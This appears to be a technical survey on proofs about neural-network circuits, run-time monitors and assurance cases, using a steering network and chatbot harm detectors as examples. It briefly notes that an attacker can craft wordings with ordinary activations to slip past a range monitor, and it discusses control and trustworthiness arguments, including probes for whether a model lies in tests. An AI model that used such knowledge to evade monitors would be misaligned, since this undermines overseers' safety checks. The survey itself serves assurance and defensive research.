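Other researchers prove things about a circuit, the part of a network that seems to produce a particular behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a circuit with the whole network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, compares one with a short program. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, study whether the same circuit would turn up again if researchers had collected slightly different examples. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, copies a model block by block and bounds the difference between the copy and the original. All four offer certificates or proofs, but the proved statements and their domains differ a great deal:

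| Work | What the proof establishes | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the whole network's output | Small balls around given images, for small image networks |
| Somani | The circuit chooses the same closing quotation mark as the program, even after small changes to its last activation | 1,280 listed prompts, for a rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small |
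| Anani and colleagues | The same components stay in the circuit, with 99.9% confidence | Any change to at most a fixed number of the examples used to find it |
| Andric | If the error of every block is bounded, so is the error of the whole copy | All inputs, provided the block bounds hold for all inputs |

Hadad and colleagues showed experimentally that sampling can mislead. They fed the same image to the network and the circuit and had a verifier bound the difference between the outputs. Circuits chosen by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the ball in only 46.5% of cases for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and in 9.5% for TaxiNet, the taxiing network. Circuits chosen with the verifier always stayed within the tolerance and were only slightly larger. Finding one for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second by sampling.

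Somani's proof needs no learned detector, because a short program can find the opening mark in the tokens and return the closing mark that matches it. To get a proof, Somani still had to remove the model's normalisation layers and replace attention heads with small programs. Circuits found in the model without these changes were nearly right but seldom exactly right. One chose correctly on 511 of 512 fresh prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

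Somani also found that the model has a second way to close quotations. With two important heads switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof about one circuit therefore does not show which route the model takes. The proof also does not extend beyond the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample just outside them.

Anani and colleagues address one doubt about the concept link, that a result may depend on which examples somebody happened to collect. They delete each example with a probability of 60%, search for the circuit in what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in more than about 95% of the searches. With these settings, the theorem covers a change to one example, though with larger collections it can cover more changes. It does not cover kinds of examples missing from the collection,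 such as crocodiles in water.

On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits recognised their class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified ones, and were about half the size. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, a certified circuit recognised its class 94% of the time and the full network only 7%. But each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The scores therefore measure misses but not false alarms.

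Andric's theorem is a universal statement, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. If block i of the copy has an error of at most εᵢ, and block j magnifies a difference in its input by at most a factor of Lⱼ, the error of the whole copy is at most the sum of each εᵢ multiplied by the Lⱼ of all later blocks. Andric measured the errors on ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. For five blocks of TinyLlama, which has 22 blocks, the calculated factors were between 160,000 and 600,000. If all the factors are at least 100,000, the theorem allows an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to about 10¹⁰² by the last, but the largest error Andric observed was about 2. The blocks are exact copies of the model's own weights, so the errors come only from rounding and other numerical differences. The certificates for individual blocks record measurements that anyone can repeat, and they establish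 nothing about other prompts.

### Range monitors and the misses they do not see

Proofs like these can cover only what researchers thought of before the system went into use. A monitor checks an assumption on each new input while the system is in use. The simplest kind is a range monitor, which raises an alarm if any neuron at the cut layer takes a value outside the range it had over the training examples. Cheng and colleagues added a monitor of this kind to their region.

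After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, such as handing control to a driver. If the fallback is safe, departures from S no longer lead to unsafe outputs, and δ becomes the rate of interruptions. This works only if alarms are rare. A monitor for the Llama box of Kezins and colleagues would have raised an alarm for most held-out harmful prompts.

The monitor does not reduce γ, the joint miss probability. In the steering example, the detector accepts an activation when z₁ − z₂ is at least 1, and the region S requires z₂ to be at most 1.5. Suppose the encoder turns an image of a right bend into z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1. The activation lies in S, so the monitor raises no alarm. But z₁ − z₂ is 0, so the detector rejects the activation and the proof does not apply. The head computes 1 − 2 = −1, an unsafe steering value.

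Such cases are probably common among misses. If the encoder mistakes a right bend for a straight road, it will produce the activation of a straight road, and the training images contain many straight roads. A range monitor detects only unfamiliar activations, so it would miss this error. An attacker can exploit this by looking for wordings with ordinary activations. In the attack on the biology features, for example, the activations stayed inside the box around the paraphrases, so a monitor for that box would not have detected the attack.

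A different check can replace the proof for a simple rule like the one about steering. For each image, software runs the detector and the head. If the detector reports a right bend and the head's output is strongly left, the software replaces that output with a safe one. An unsafe output on a right bend can then get through only if the detector misses the bend, so its probability is at most γ. This check needs no region or verifier, and the bound no longer includes δ. Content filters for chatbots work similarly.

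But blocking makes false alarms more dangerous. If the detector mistakes a left bend for a right bend, the software will stop the car from steering left when it needs to. During verification, the same mistake would only produce a counterexample. A proof that the head never breaks the rule in S also means the software will never have to intervene there, which is useful when no safe fallback exists.

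Checking the current output is not enough for some safety rules, because they concern what will happen over the next minute. An underwater vehicle can make a reasonable turn now and still be bound to hit a pipeline in 20 seconds. A proof about the whole system is more useful for these rules, but it depends on assumptions about where the vehicle is and how it moves.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

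Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed a method called CoCo for this situation. They point out that many anomaly detectors have no direct connection to a guarantee. For example, it is unclear how much an unusual image of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car will not collide. CoCo starts from the proof and monitors its assumptions.

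In the first step, engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and combine these assumptions into a logical formula that is sufficient for safety. For example, if the system is safe when either of two sensors works, the formula is "A₁ or A₂". In both of the paper's case studies, the formula is "A₁ and A₂". To find an assumption about the starting position, they divide the possible positions into small cells, verify each cell separately, and assume that the system starts in one of the cells that passed.

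In the second step, they build a monitor for each assumption. From the measurements so far, the monitor estimates the probability that the assumption holds. This confidence should be calibrated, which means that the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which the monitor outputs 0.8. Raw monitors are often badly calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct each output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · ln(m/(1 − m)) + d))

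and choose the numbers c and d using recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held. For example, if c = −0.5 and d = 0, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. They can also choose c and d so that overconfidence counts as a worse error than excessive caution.

The third step combines the confidences into one number. The product M₁M₂ is the correct confidence in "A₁ and A₂" if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. The alternative is a weighted average that gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. If the monitors output 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.18, while the average with equal weights is 0.55. The product seems the better summary, because the proof does not apply if either assumption fails.

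Dependence between the assumptions usually matters less than one might expect. If each holds 90% of the time, multiplying gives an estimate that both hold 81% of the time. The true figure is between 80%, if they never fail together, and 90%, if they always do, so the estimate is either too cautious or only slightly too high.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove error bounds for two assumptions under some conditions, including that the assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. If the monitors' confidences are never wrong by more than e₁ and e₂, the average calibration error of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

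√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, this comes to about 0.19. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it is almost useless.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove that when the product of the two monitors' confidences equals x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). With errors of 0.05, a product of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 72%. Even with perfect monitors the guarantee would be only 81%, because the theorem uses only the fact that each monitor's confidence is at least x. They therefore also tried squaring the product to get a more cautious estimate.

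The proof from the first step shows that the assumptions together imply safety, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. A combined monitor that is not overconfident about the assumptions is therefore not overconfident about safety either. It can underestimate the probability of safety, since a system may stay safe by luck when an assumption fails.

### Results on a mountain car and an underwater vehicle

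In the mountain car, a standard simulated problem, a weak car has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A neural network controls it from noisy measurements. The safety proof assumes that the car's starting position and the noise lie in the verified set, and that the car moves as the model predicts, on the gentler of two possible hills. One monitor checks the first assumption by simulating many possible starting points and weighting them by how well they fit the measurements. The other checks the second by testing whether the last six measurements are consistent with the model.

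In the second study, a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The first assumption is that its distance and heading lie in the verified set, and the second is that it moves as the model predicts. In a third of the runs, one fin stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. Ruchkin and colleagues collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle, and measured how well each monitor predicted whether the run would be safe. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling safe cases from unsafe ones, along with its calibration error:

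| Monitor | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

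Separate teams can develop the monitors for the first two combination methods, but the last two need recordings of both monitors running together. Combining the monitors improved the prediction of safety in every case, and the product did better than the average, as the theorems suggest. Monitoring assumptions works here because when an assumption failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the vehicle only 6%.

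These monitors are too inaccurate to be the final safeguard. In the worst range of confidence values, the product was overconfident by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Penalising overconfidence more heavily removed this error for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The confidence of the car's second monitor became more conservative on average, but less conservative above 90%, where an operator would trust it most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for final decisions.

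### Applying the idea to a concept link

A driving rule with a learned detector would have two assumptions to monitor, that the activation lies in S and that the detector is right about the road. Software can check the first exactly, so confidence in it is always 0 or 1. The second needs a monitor with its own evidence about the road, because one that reads only the encoder's activations would repeat the encoder's mistake. The monitors in the two case studies had their own evidence because a false assumption shows up in later measurements, for example when a vehicle with a stuck fin turns less than the model predicts. A missed bend may also show up if the car drifts towards the edge of its lane or a map shows a curve ahead.

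Calibrating the second monitor would also take labelled images, and the calibration could fail on roads unlike those in the images. The concept link would therefore still need testing, but the monitor could catch some misses in time to act on them. Catching misses is harder for a chatbot, because a harmful request that the detector misses leaves no physical trace. The nearest substitute is to check the reply as well as the request, preferably with a separate model.

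Interest in such monitors has continued. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) classifies the assumptions behind guarantees for software-controlled machines and cites CoCo. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) covers calibrated safety predictions for systems that steer by camera images. This setting is closer to the Audi network than either of CoCo's case studies is.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does some of the proof while the system is running. Its monitor observes the current state, computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, and verifies a learned safety function on that region. This avoids verifying the function for every state in advance or estimating which states will occur. The result holds only for the near future, so the monitor has to repeat the work as the system moves. The method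 also assumes that the monitor has access to the system's state. For a car with a camera, that state includes whether the road bends right, which a learned detector would have to supply.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that a run-time monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the events that the monitor checks. A monitor for "the car steered left on a right bend" can read the steering angle directly, but it needs a detector, a map or a person to identify the bend.

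## Weighing the two parts in an assurance case

A regulator deciding whether to approve a car has to weigh the proof, the test results and any run-time monitor together. An assurance case arranges them as a tree, with the claim the regulator cares about at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the tree might fail.

### The guarantee as a tree of claims

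Suppose the top claim for the steering network is that, on an approved route, at most 0.2% of the images that show a right bend lead to a suggestion to steer strongly left. Four narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Proved property: the head never steers strongly left on an activation in S that the detector accepts | An UNSAT answer, with a certificate that a separate program has checked | The query contains a wrong sign; rounding changes the head's output; the detector accepts nothing in S |
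| Region assumption: at most 0.1% of right bends produce an activation outside S | Counts on images from the route | All the images come from one season |
| Concept link: the detector rejects at most 0.1% of right bends | A labelled sample without misses | Labellers overlooked gentle bends; engineers retrained the detector on the sample |
| Match: the network in the car is the one that engineers verified and tested | Identical weights in both | Somebody compressed the weights later; the car's software crops images differently |

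The top claim follows from the four claims by the bound γ + δ, applied to right bends only, so the limits on misses and on departures from S add up to 0.2%. The derivation is mathematical, so nearly all the doubt lies in the four claims.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater, and all three can apply to the concept link. A fresh sample in which the detector misses 2% of right bends would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim. Wrong labels would be an undermining defeater, because they make the evidence unreliable. Correctly labelled images from a different road would be an undercutting defeater, because the evidence would be sound but would not support this particular claim.

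Systems engineers draw a related distinction between verification and validation. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, describe verifying a system as finding out whether it fulfils its requirements, and validating its requirements as finding out whether fulfilling them would satisfy the needs behind them. The proved property belongs to verification, but the concept link belongs to validation because people need safe steering on real bends and the requirement covers only what the detector accepts.

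Engineers can check most of the match claim mechanically. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching every safety claim about a model to the model's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Each record also lists the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the dataset and software version. A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but the software around them may still differ.

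### A chain instead of two legs

Safety engineers often support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, cite a 2007 study by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that combines testing and formal verification in this way. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two doubts are independent, the probability that both legs fail is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

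The proof and the test in a two-part guarantee support different claims, and the top claim needs both. This differs from an argument with two legs, where each leg supports the top claim on its own, but the two are easy to confuse because both can consist of a proof and a test. If the detector does not recognise right bends, the proof has no bearing on roads, and if the proof is wrong, the head may steer left even with a perfect detector. The doubts therefore add up, so a doubt of 0.1% in the proof and 5% in the concept link gives a combined doubt of up to 5.1%. Treating the proof and the test as legs and multiplying their doubts would give 0.005%, about a thousandth of that.

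A real second leg would have to support the top claim without the first. Direct testing of the whole network does this.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. Its standard is indefeasibility, which means that developers should have considered and answered doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to deploy. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) explain in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, developers first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and resolve them, and finally judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They can also add probabilities once the case has passed the soundness check.

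The method separates what was measured from what the measurement is taken to show. For the concept link, the measured claim might be that the detector accepted all 3,000 labelled right bends, and the useful claim is that it rejects at most 0.1% of right bends on the approved route. Few people would dispute the measured claim, but the step to the useful claim is open to doubt because it depends on the labels, the choice of images and the independence of the sample. For the proof, the corresponding step is from "the verifier returned UNSAT for this file" to "the head in the car has the property".

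Bloomfield and Rushby judge how much a piece of evidence adds by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One of their measures is the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods. A sample of 3,000 right bends with no misses is over 200 times as likely from a detector with a miss rate of 0.02% as from one with a miss rate of 0.2%, so it is strong evidence for the lower miss rate. If a proof is vacuous because the detector rejects everything, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the proof adds nothing to the case.

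The 2022 report gives two rules for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in the claims below it in the tree. The sum-of-doubts rule defines doubt as 1 minus confidence, and holds that the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims below it. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe this rule as assuming independence. It doesn't need that assumption, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The product rule multiplies the confidences, which is exact if the claims are independent or if assessors judge each claim assuming the earlier ones are true.

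Under both rules, small doubts accumulate quickly. *Assurance 2.0*, the 2020 manifesto for the method, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. Suppose every claim rests on four others and assessors have 99% confidence in each piece of evidence at the bottom. The product rule then gives 96% confidence one level up, 85% at the second level, 52% at the third and about 7% at the fourth.

Barrett and colleagues applied the rules to a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components: three claims (about detecting the attack, updating the safety case and shutting down the model), an assumption behind each of these, and an assumption that the three activities follow one another without delay. With the confidences they had assumed for illustration,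 the product rule gave 20% confidence in the overall claim and the sum-of-doubts rule gave zero. Under either rule, 95% confidence would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult to achieve.

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use, because both give very low results that hardly depend on the shape of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the claims relate. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the sum of doubts gives 55%, the product 61%, a plain average 85%, and the formula for independent legs 99.7%. They use the average when each claim covers a separate part of the problem, such as a different hazard. They keep the product for claims that build on each other. Their example is the case that Barrett and colleagues studied, where an attack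 must be detected before anyone can respond to it.

The two-part guarantee is also a chain of this kind, so the older rules still suit it. Averaging would be wrong because confidence in the whole chain can't exceed confidence in its weakest claim. Confidences of 99.9%, 99% and 95% average about 98%, but confidence in the chain can be at most 95%.

### Which doubt to reduce

Suppose assessors put the doubt at 0.1% for the proof, 1% for the region assumption and 5% for the concept link, and take the match for granted. The sum of doubts is 6.1%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 93.9%. (The product rule gives 93.96%, which is almost the same.) The table shows what different improvements would achieve:

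| Change | Total doubt | Confidence at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Perfect proof | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| Region doubt halved | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Perfect proof and no region doubt | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| Link doubt halved | 3.6% | 96.4% |

Making the proof perfect raises confidence in the guarantee by 0.1 percentage points, while halving the doubt about the concept link raises it by 2.5. These figures are invented, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them, because halving the link doubt helps more than perfecting the proof whenever the link doubt is more than twice the proof doubt. The proof doubt of 0.1% assumes a checked certificate, given how many tools returned bad answers in the 2026 verifier competition. An unchecked answer might deserve a doubt of several percent, in which case adding a checker could help most.

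It can even make sense to accept a weaker proof. A less rigorous verification method might raise the doubt about the proof from 0.1% to 1%, adding 0.9 points to the total. But if the method could handle a larger head, engineers could cut the network at a layer where the detector works better. If that lowered the doubt about the link from 5% to 3%, the total would still fall by about 1.1 points.

It is usually sensible to test the detector before spending weeks on the verifier. Barrett and colleagues recommend investigating a defeater early if it is likely to prove right, is easy to check or would force large changes to the system or the argument. The concept link fits this description. If it fails, engineers may have to change the detector or move the cut, and either change makes the existing proof useless. If the proof fails instead and engineers retrain only the head, the labelled sample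 for the detector is still valid.

### From doubt about a claim to a chance of failure

The case now contains two kinds of number, a failure rate inside the claim and a degree of doubt about the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine, and past forecasts may show that such predictions come true 95% of the time. The 95% measures how good the forecasts are, whatever they predict. An engineer who wants a single figure for the risk on the next right bend has to combine the two.

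Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, study this problem for an expert who is willing to state only one thing: confidence of 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y. The most cautious reading fills in the rest pessimistically. With probability 1 − x the rate is at most y, so assume that it is exactly y. With probability x the rate is higher than y by an unknown amount, so assume that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

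(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

If engineers have 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is at most 0.1%, then by the formula, the chance that it misses the next right bend is at most 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt about the claimed rate, so the bound would still be 5.0% if that rate were ten times lower. For the whole chain, a top claim of 0.2% with a doubt of 6.1% gives a bound of 6.3%.

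Bishop and colleagues asked whether an informal line of reasoning they had met in practice was justified. An assessor who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.001% may think it safe to treat a rate of 0.1% as certain. Under the formula, the assessor has to allow for a rate of about 1%, ten times higher. To use 0.1% in later calculations, the assessor needs more than 99.9% confidence, however low the originally claimed rate is. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism very unforgiving, at least until extensive failure-free operation supplements the assessor's judgement.

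Much of the detector's 5.1% comes from the custom of quoting 95% confidence. A sample of 3,000 right bends with no misses supports 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, but it also supports 99.97% confidence that the rate is at most 0.27%. The formula gives only 0.30% for the second pair of numbers, so accepting a weaker bound on the miss rate in exchange for more confidence can greatly lower the result. This calculation treats statistical confidence as a degree of belief, which is reasonable only if the engineers had no strong opinion beforehand.

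More images of the same kind do not reduce doubts about the assumptions behind the sample. If there is a 2% chance that the images do not represent the route, the cautious figure rises from 0.30% to about 2.3%. Bloomfield (2024) gives a version of the formula that assumes a maximum failure rate in the worst case instead of certain failure. If engineers could show that the detector would miss at most 10% of right bends even on unfamiliar stretches of the route, the figure would fall to about 0.5%.

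### How a proof can count as a probability

A proof is either correct or not, but we can still give a probability that it is correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, do so by treating simple software as "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. Assessors can't be sure that a program is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it isn't.

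Littlewood and Rushby started from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was perfect, so the channel was required to fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The backup channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel can shut the reactor down. Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is usually wrong, because an emergency that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the main channel's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup contains a fault is fixed by its design and doesn't depend on how difficult the emergency is. The product is an upper bound on the system's failure rate, provided that both numbers are known. In practice assessors only have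 beliefs about them, and those beliefs may depend on each other.

In Littlewood and Rushby's account, the evidence that a channel is probably perfect includes a formal proof that the software meets its specification, high confidence that the specification captures the critical properties, and the absence of failures in tests. The second item corresponds to the concept link.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same idea for a single system. Its chance of failure is the probability that it has a fault, multiplied by its failure rate if it does. With 90% confidence that there are no faults, testers need to show a failure rate of only 1% to support an overall rate of 0.1%. Similarly, if the doubt in the proof about the verified head is 0.1%, and tests show that even a faulty head would go wrong on at most 1% of the activations that the proof covers, the proof contributes a risk of at most 0.001%.

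The detector gets no such benefit, because assessors know that it has faults and can claim only the failure rate that testing supports. The difference grows with use. If assessors are 99.9% confident that the proof is correct, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the head never breaks the rule on any activation that the proof covers, however many bends the car meets. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 independent right-hand bends without a miss.

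The probabilities could be multiplied, as for Sizewell B, if the car had a backup whose specification needed no learned detector. The backup could stop the car when the measured distance to the edge of the lane fell below a limit. If the steering network fails on 0.2% of right bends and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a right bend is at most 0.002%. The failure probabilities of a guarantee's two parts can't be multiplied like this, because neither part can prevent harm when the other fails.

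### Doubts with a common cause

Developers often use the same images to draw the region and to test the detector, so a gap in those images can weaken the claims about both. If the images include no tunnels, for example, the region will probably leave out the activations of tunnel images, and the test will not show whether the detector misses bends in tunnels.

In a chain, this overlap makes the total doubt smaller than the sum of the separate doubts. Doubts of 1% in the region assumption and 5% in the concept link add up to 6%, but the true total is 5% if the region assumption fails only in cases where the link also fails. Assessors can show the overlap in the tree by making "the images represent the route" a separate claim. If 0.8 percentage points of the doubt in each of the two claims concern whether the images represent the route, counting them once lowers the example's total, including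 doubt about the proof, from 6.1% to 5.3%. The tree then also shows that new images would strengthen both claims.

Assessors are more likely to go wrong when they estimate the separate doubts. Nearly every test image falls in the region and the detector misses none of them, but both results look good for the same reason. Assessors who don't notice this will take each result as confirming the other and underestimate both doubts.

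Multiplying the doubts of two legs also gives too low a figure if those doubts have a common cause. If engineers add a direct test of the whole network with a doubt of 5%, and the two arguments are independent, their joint doubt is only 0.3%. If the direct test uses the same labelled images, and wrong labels are the main worry in both arguments, the joint doubt could be close to 5%. In an example from the 2022 report, two kinds of separation between tasks on a computer seem to be distinct claims, but the same operating system kernel enforces both.

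In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the legs by the confidence that the legs are independent. For the unreachable code, 90% confidence in independence lowers the total from 99.5% to about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because testing would still give 95% confidence if the legs overlapped. When independence is in doubt, it is safer to use the higher of the two legs' confidence figures, an option Bloomfield and Rushby also describe.

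An error in the definition of a concept can affect both the detector and the labels used to test it. Bloomfield and Rushby model a similar case in software testing with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others. Developers write both the program and the rule for judging its test results from one specification, so an error in the specification can affect both. With the invented numbers in their example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if assessors first require a good score for how testable the specification is. For a harm detector, the specification is the written definition of "harmful", and annotators' labels are the rule for judging the tests. If the definition leaves out a type of harm, the training and test labels will too, and the detector will pass. It therefore helps if outsiders apply and criticise the definition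 before anyone trains a detector on it.

### The wording of the top claim

The confidence an assurance case can support depends heavily on its claim. Confidence in "the network never steers strongly left on a right bend" would be near zero, because every learned detector misses some cases, even though the proof is as good as before. "The head never steers strongly left on an activation in S that the detector accepts" deserves 99.9% confidence, but this claim is only about activations and does not cover roads.

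Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more confidence. For example, a developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers who want to argue for a particular reliability to state the figure in the top claim and justify it inside the argument. For a two-part guarantee, this means stating the rate, the source of the inputs and the confidence, such as a rate of at most 0.2% for right bends on this route in daylight, with 95% confidence. A regulator can then see that night driving needs a separate case.

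The defeater checklist of Barrett and colleagues includes equivocation, where a word changes meaning between levels of the tree. In their example, "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims that support them. Two-part guarantees are especially prone to equivocation because the detector is named after the concept. "Harmful" in the top claim may mean anything a safety team would want to block, while the region comes from statements about minority groups, as in the study by Kezins and colleagues. A reader of the top claim would assume much broader protection than the evidence supports. It would be clearer to describe the region by its data, as "activations like those of ToxiGen's toxic records", and to make the step from there to "harmful" a separate claim.

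Barrett and colleagues also suggest a category of contextual doubt for factors outside the developer's control, such as user behaviour. The top claim for a chatbot should therefore specify who sends the requests, since a bound for ordinary users does not cover attackers.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who studied the question for NASA, published the best-known criticism of these calculations in 2017. They examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments and found that each could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to field a critical system. Proponents had mostly illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases.

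In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a method averages the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same. In another counterexample, which uses a different method, a system's safety depends on the completeness of a list of hazards. When they lowered the confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

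Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because it calculates confidence only for arguments that have passed a logical check. A case with 0.01% confidence in its list of hazards would fail that check. If somebody did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula would multiply by 0.01% and give a confidence near zero. On the splitting example, they answer that each smaller claim would rest on less evidence and so deserve less confidence.

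In principle, splitting a claim in a chain into more parts doesn't change the total confidence. If a claim deserves 95% confidence, the confidences in its parts must multiply to 95%, however many parts there are, provided each part is judged assuming the earlier ones hold. But people don't judge this way. An assessor who writes 99% beside every claim will get a lower total for a more detailed tree. Barrett and colleagues also point out that a more thorough case tends to get a lower score.

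Another criticism is that the numbers at the bottom of the tree are opinions. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts. This can make the estimates more consistent, but they may still be wrong. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence.

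Expressing confidence in words also has problems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They balance this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' worries about how the seals would behave in the cold. Developers can avoid probabilities by counting defeaters, reporting "9|12" if they have resolved 9 of the 12 they identified. This shows progress, but the count gives an unrepresentative test sample the same weight as a minor gap in the documentation.

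Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures are unreliable and suggest using them to compare arguments and find weak spots. The worked example suits that use because its ranking of improvements survives large errors in the inputs. The numbers for a two-part guarantee are also less arbitrary than most, because sampling measures part of the doubt about the concept link. Whether the sample is representative and the labels are right is still a matter of judgment. A sensible case would report the measured part as a statistical bound and describe the rest in words, with a range of values to show how much it matters.

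Any assessment made before a system goes into use can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear power station as examples. Putting the doubt at only 0.1% is a strong claim about how reliably people notice their own mistakes, and a formal proof does not justify it without a checked certificate and a second check of the query.

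### Evidence from activations in AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues study an AI safety case that uses an inability argument, which holds that a model can't cause a certain harm even without safeguards. They start from a published template for cyber misuse. The parts they work out in detail use evidence about incident monitoring, the time needed to update the safety case, emergency shutdown tests and financial losses from past attacks, but none from activations. That is reasonable for an inability argument, because a model that lacks an ability can't use it, whatever its activations represent.

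Inability arguments become weaker as models improve. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to move on to control arguments, in which safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm, and then to trustworthiness arguments, in which the model could cause harm but won't. Activations matter more in both than in inability arguments. A control argument may rely on a probe that flags harmful requests, and a trustworthiness argument may rely on evidence that a model is not lying in its tests. Developers already study probes for use in products, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows. But a probe that works as one filter among several needs much less support than a probe on which a safety claim depends, because another filter may catch the requests it misses. When the safety claim depends on the probe, the probe's miss rate directly affects the top claim.

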